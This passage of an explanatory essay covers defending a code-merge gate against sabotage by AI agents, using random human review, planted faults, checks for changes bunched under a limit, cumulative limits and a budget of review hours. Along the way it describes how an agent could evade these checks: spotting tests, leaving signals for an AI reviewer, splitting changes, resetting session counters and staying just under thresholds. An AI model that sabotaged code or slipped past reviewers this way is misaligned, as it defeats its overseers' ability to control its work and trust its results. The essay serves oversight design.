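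This test would not catch a reviewer that detects it is being tested. A simple program could also standardise the code's layout and names and remove its comments before the AI reviewer sees it, so that the author has fewer places to leave a signal or an instruction. A second reviewer should see the original, because comments also contain useful explanations.

### Random samples and planted faults

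A saboteur can try to lower a change's risk score or deceive an AI reviewer, but it can't influence a fair random draw. If people read 5% of changes chosen at random, each sabotaged change has a 5% chance of being read. That is poor protection against a single disastrous change, but it works better against diffuse sabotage, because a saboteur that makes 200 harmful changes should expect reviewers to read about ten of them.

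Random samples can also be used to estimate how much harm the other methods let through. Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen changes that an AI reviewer approved and find nothing wrong. If they never miss a fault, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the approved changes are faulty. RADAR has merged 332,000 changes, and 1% of those would still be more than 3,000.

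Reviewers miss some faults. If they recognise only 60% of them, the same clean sample is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 1.7%, and if they recognise only 10%, with a rate of up to about 10%. The organisation therefore can't conclude much from a sample until it knows how often its reviewers miss faults, which it can measure by planting some.

Many airport X-ray machines do this by inserting pictures of weapons or bombs into images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. The screener responds as usual, and the machine then reveals that the threat was fake. This measures how many planted threats each screener catches during ordinary work, when real threats are extremely rare.

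Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, recommended basing such scores on enough pooled results for a proper statistical analysis, and on a large collection of images that represents the items screeners are supposed to find. Scores also depend on how hard each image is, which varies with factors such as the angle of the object and the clutter in the bag.

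The same cautions apply to code. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. An organisation that plants five faults a week would need 20 weeks to get the narrower range for its reviewers as a group, and far longer to compare individuals.

More realistic tests can show that a gate misses more than people expected. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. This failure rate could not have been calculated from the number of real weapons that screeners had confiscated, because nobody knew how many others had got through.

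For a merge gate, the planted faults should include ordinary security bugs and slight distortions of results, such as dropping answers that time out or rounding a score down. A reviewer's success at catching the bugs is weak evidence that they would catch the distortions. The gate's software must refuse to merge a planted fault even if every reviewer approves it, and the list of planted faults should be stored where the agents can't read it.

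AI reviewers should face the same tests. Monperrus proposes measuring what share of planted or independently confirmed defects a reviewing agent detects, and what share reach production after it approves them. The second measure will miss sabotage that nobody discovers, so planted defects matter more when testing for sabotage.

A random sample works as a gate only if people read it before the changes take effect. RADAR's delay before merging would allow this. The system could pick changes at random as the AI reviewer approves them, and hold those until a person has read them.

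### Changes that stop just below the limit

Any fixed limit gives authors a reason to stay under it. If a change of more than 500 lines needs a second reviewer, an author with 900 lines can submit two changes of 450.

Public purchasing has the same problem, because officials often have to hold an open competition for contracts above a certain value. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied Czech contracts after a reform let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below set values, and found that contracts bunched just under those values. Without manipulation, the number of contracts should change smoothly with value. A pile just below the limit and a gap just above it suggest that people adjusted the values or split the work.

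An organisation can look for the same pattern in its gate's records. Suppose about 100 changes a month fall into each narrow band of risk scores, but 160 fall into the band just below the limit. If changes arrive independently, a band's count would typically vary by about ten, so chance is unlikely to explain the extra 60.

Changes may bunch below the limit for innocent reasons. For large changes, Meta's warning screen recommends "incremental smaller changes", which are easier to review. In Paraspatki and colleagues' trial, the share of risky changes whose final version fell below the limit was 9.6% higher with the extra reviewer and warning. Many of those authors probably made their changes safer. Bunching shows that authors respond to a limit, but someone has to read the changes to find out why.

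A cumulative limit removes much of the benefit of splitting. EU procurement law, for example, generally requires buyers to add up the value of all the lots in a project when deciding whether the law applies. For regular purchases, they can count similar contracts over twelve months.

Suppose a company lets a change to the counting program merge without human approval if it removes less than 1% of the answers. Twenty changes that each remove just under 1% would together remove about 18%. If the company also requires approval once the total removed since the last human review exceeds 2%, the third such change goes to a person. That person should compare the current program with the last approved version.

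The total has to cover all changes that affect the same result, whichever session or agent made them. If it resets with each session, an agent can clear it by opening a new one, and if it covers only one agent, two copies can split the work. RADAR caps the number of changes that each type of AI task can merge per day, with caps ranging from 10 to 2,000. This prevents a flood of changes but doesn't limit their combined effect, and the count resets daily.

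An agent could also evade a cumulative limit by staying just under it, for example by stopping at 1.9%. Randomly reviewing some changes below the limit helps, because then no amount of change is certain to escape review. The company can also hide exact risk scores so that agents can't use the scores to adjust a change until it passes.

### Dividing 100 reviewer hours

Suppose that each week a company merges 2,000 changes and has 100 hours of human review time. Reading every change would take 1,000 hours at half an hour each. Two AI reviewers from different developers therefore read every change, and the human reviewers divide their time as follows.

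| Use of reviewers' time | Changes | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change to listed safety-critical code | 40 | 30 minutes | 20 |
| The highest risk scores among the rest | 50 | 30 minutes | 25 |
| Changes that either AI reviewer questions | 60 | 15 minutes | 15 |
| A random sample of everything else | 50 | 30 minutes | 25 |
| Planted faults, including five hours to prepare them | 20 | 30 minutes | 15 |

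Suppose a saboteur makes ten harmful changes in a week, four of them to the listed code, and people recognise 60% of the harmful changes they read. If the company spent all 100 hours on the 200 changes with the highest risk scores, and the sabotage scored no higher than average, people would read about one of the ten and catch 0.6 on average. If it divided the hours instead, they would read all four changes to the listed code and catch 2.4 of them on average. They would catch about 0.2 more among the changes selected by score or at random, for a total of 2.6, not counting any that the AI reviewers question.

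Nearly all of the improvement comes from reviewing the files on the list, which takes a fifth of the time. A saboteur that knew the list could avoid those files, so the list needs regular additions. But the saboteur would then have to find another way to distort the results the company cares about most.

The drawback is weaker protection against accidents. In Meta's test, holding the riskiest 10% of changes would have caught 42% of incidents, and holding 5% would have caught 26%. This company's human reviewers read only the riskiest 2.5%, so it relies on its AI reviewers and tests to catch more of the honest mistakes. A company that mainly fears outages should move review hours from the random sample to the changes with the highest risk scores.

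The random sample catches very little in any one week. After six weeks, though, reviewers have read 300 changes that would otherwise have gone unread, and have been tested on 120 planted faults. If they caught 72 of the planted faults and found nothing wrong in the sample, the company can be fairly confident that less than about 2% of its unread changes contain faults of the kinds it planted. If they caught only 36, the company should give them more time for each change, even though they would then read fewer.
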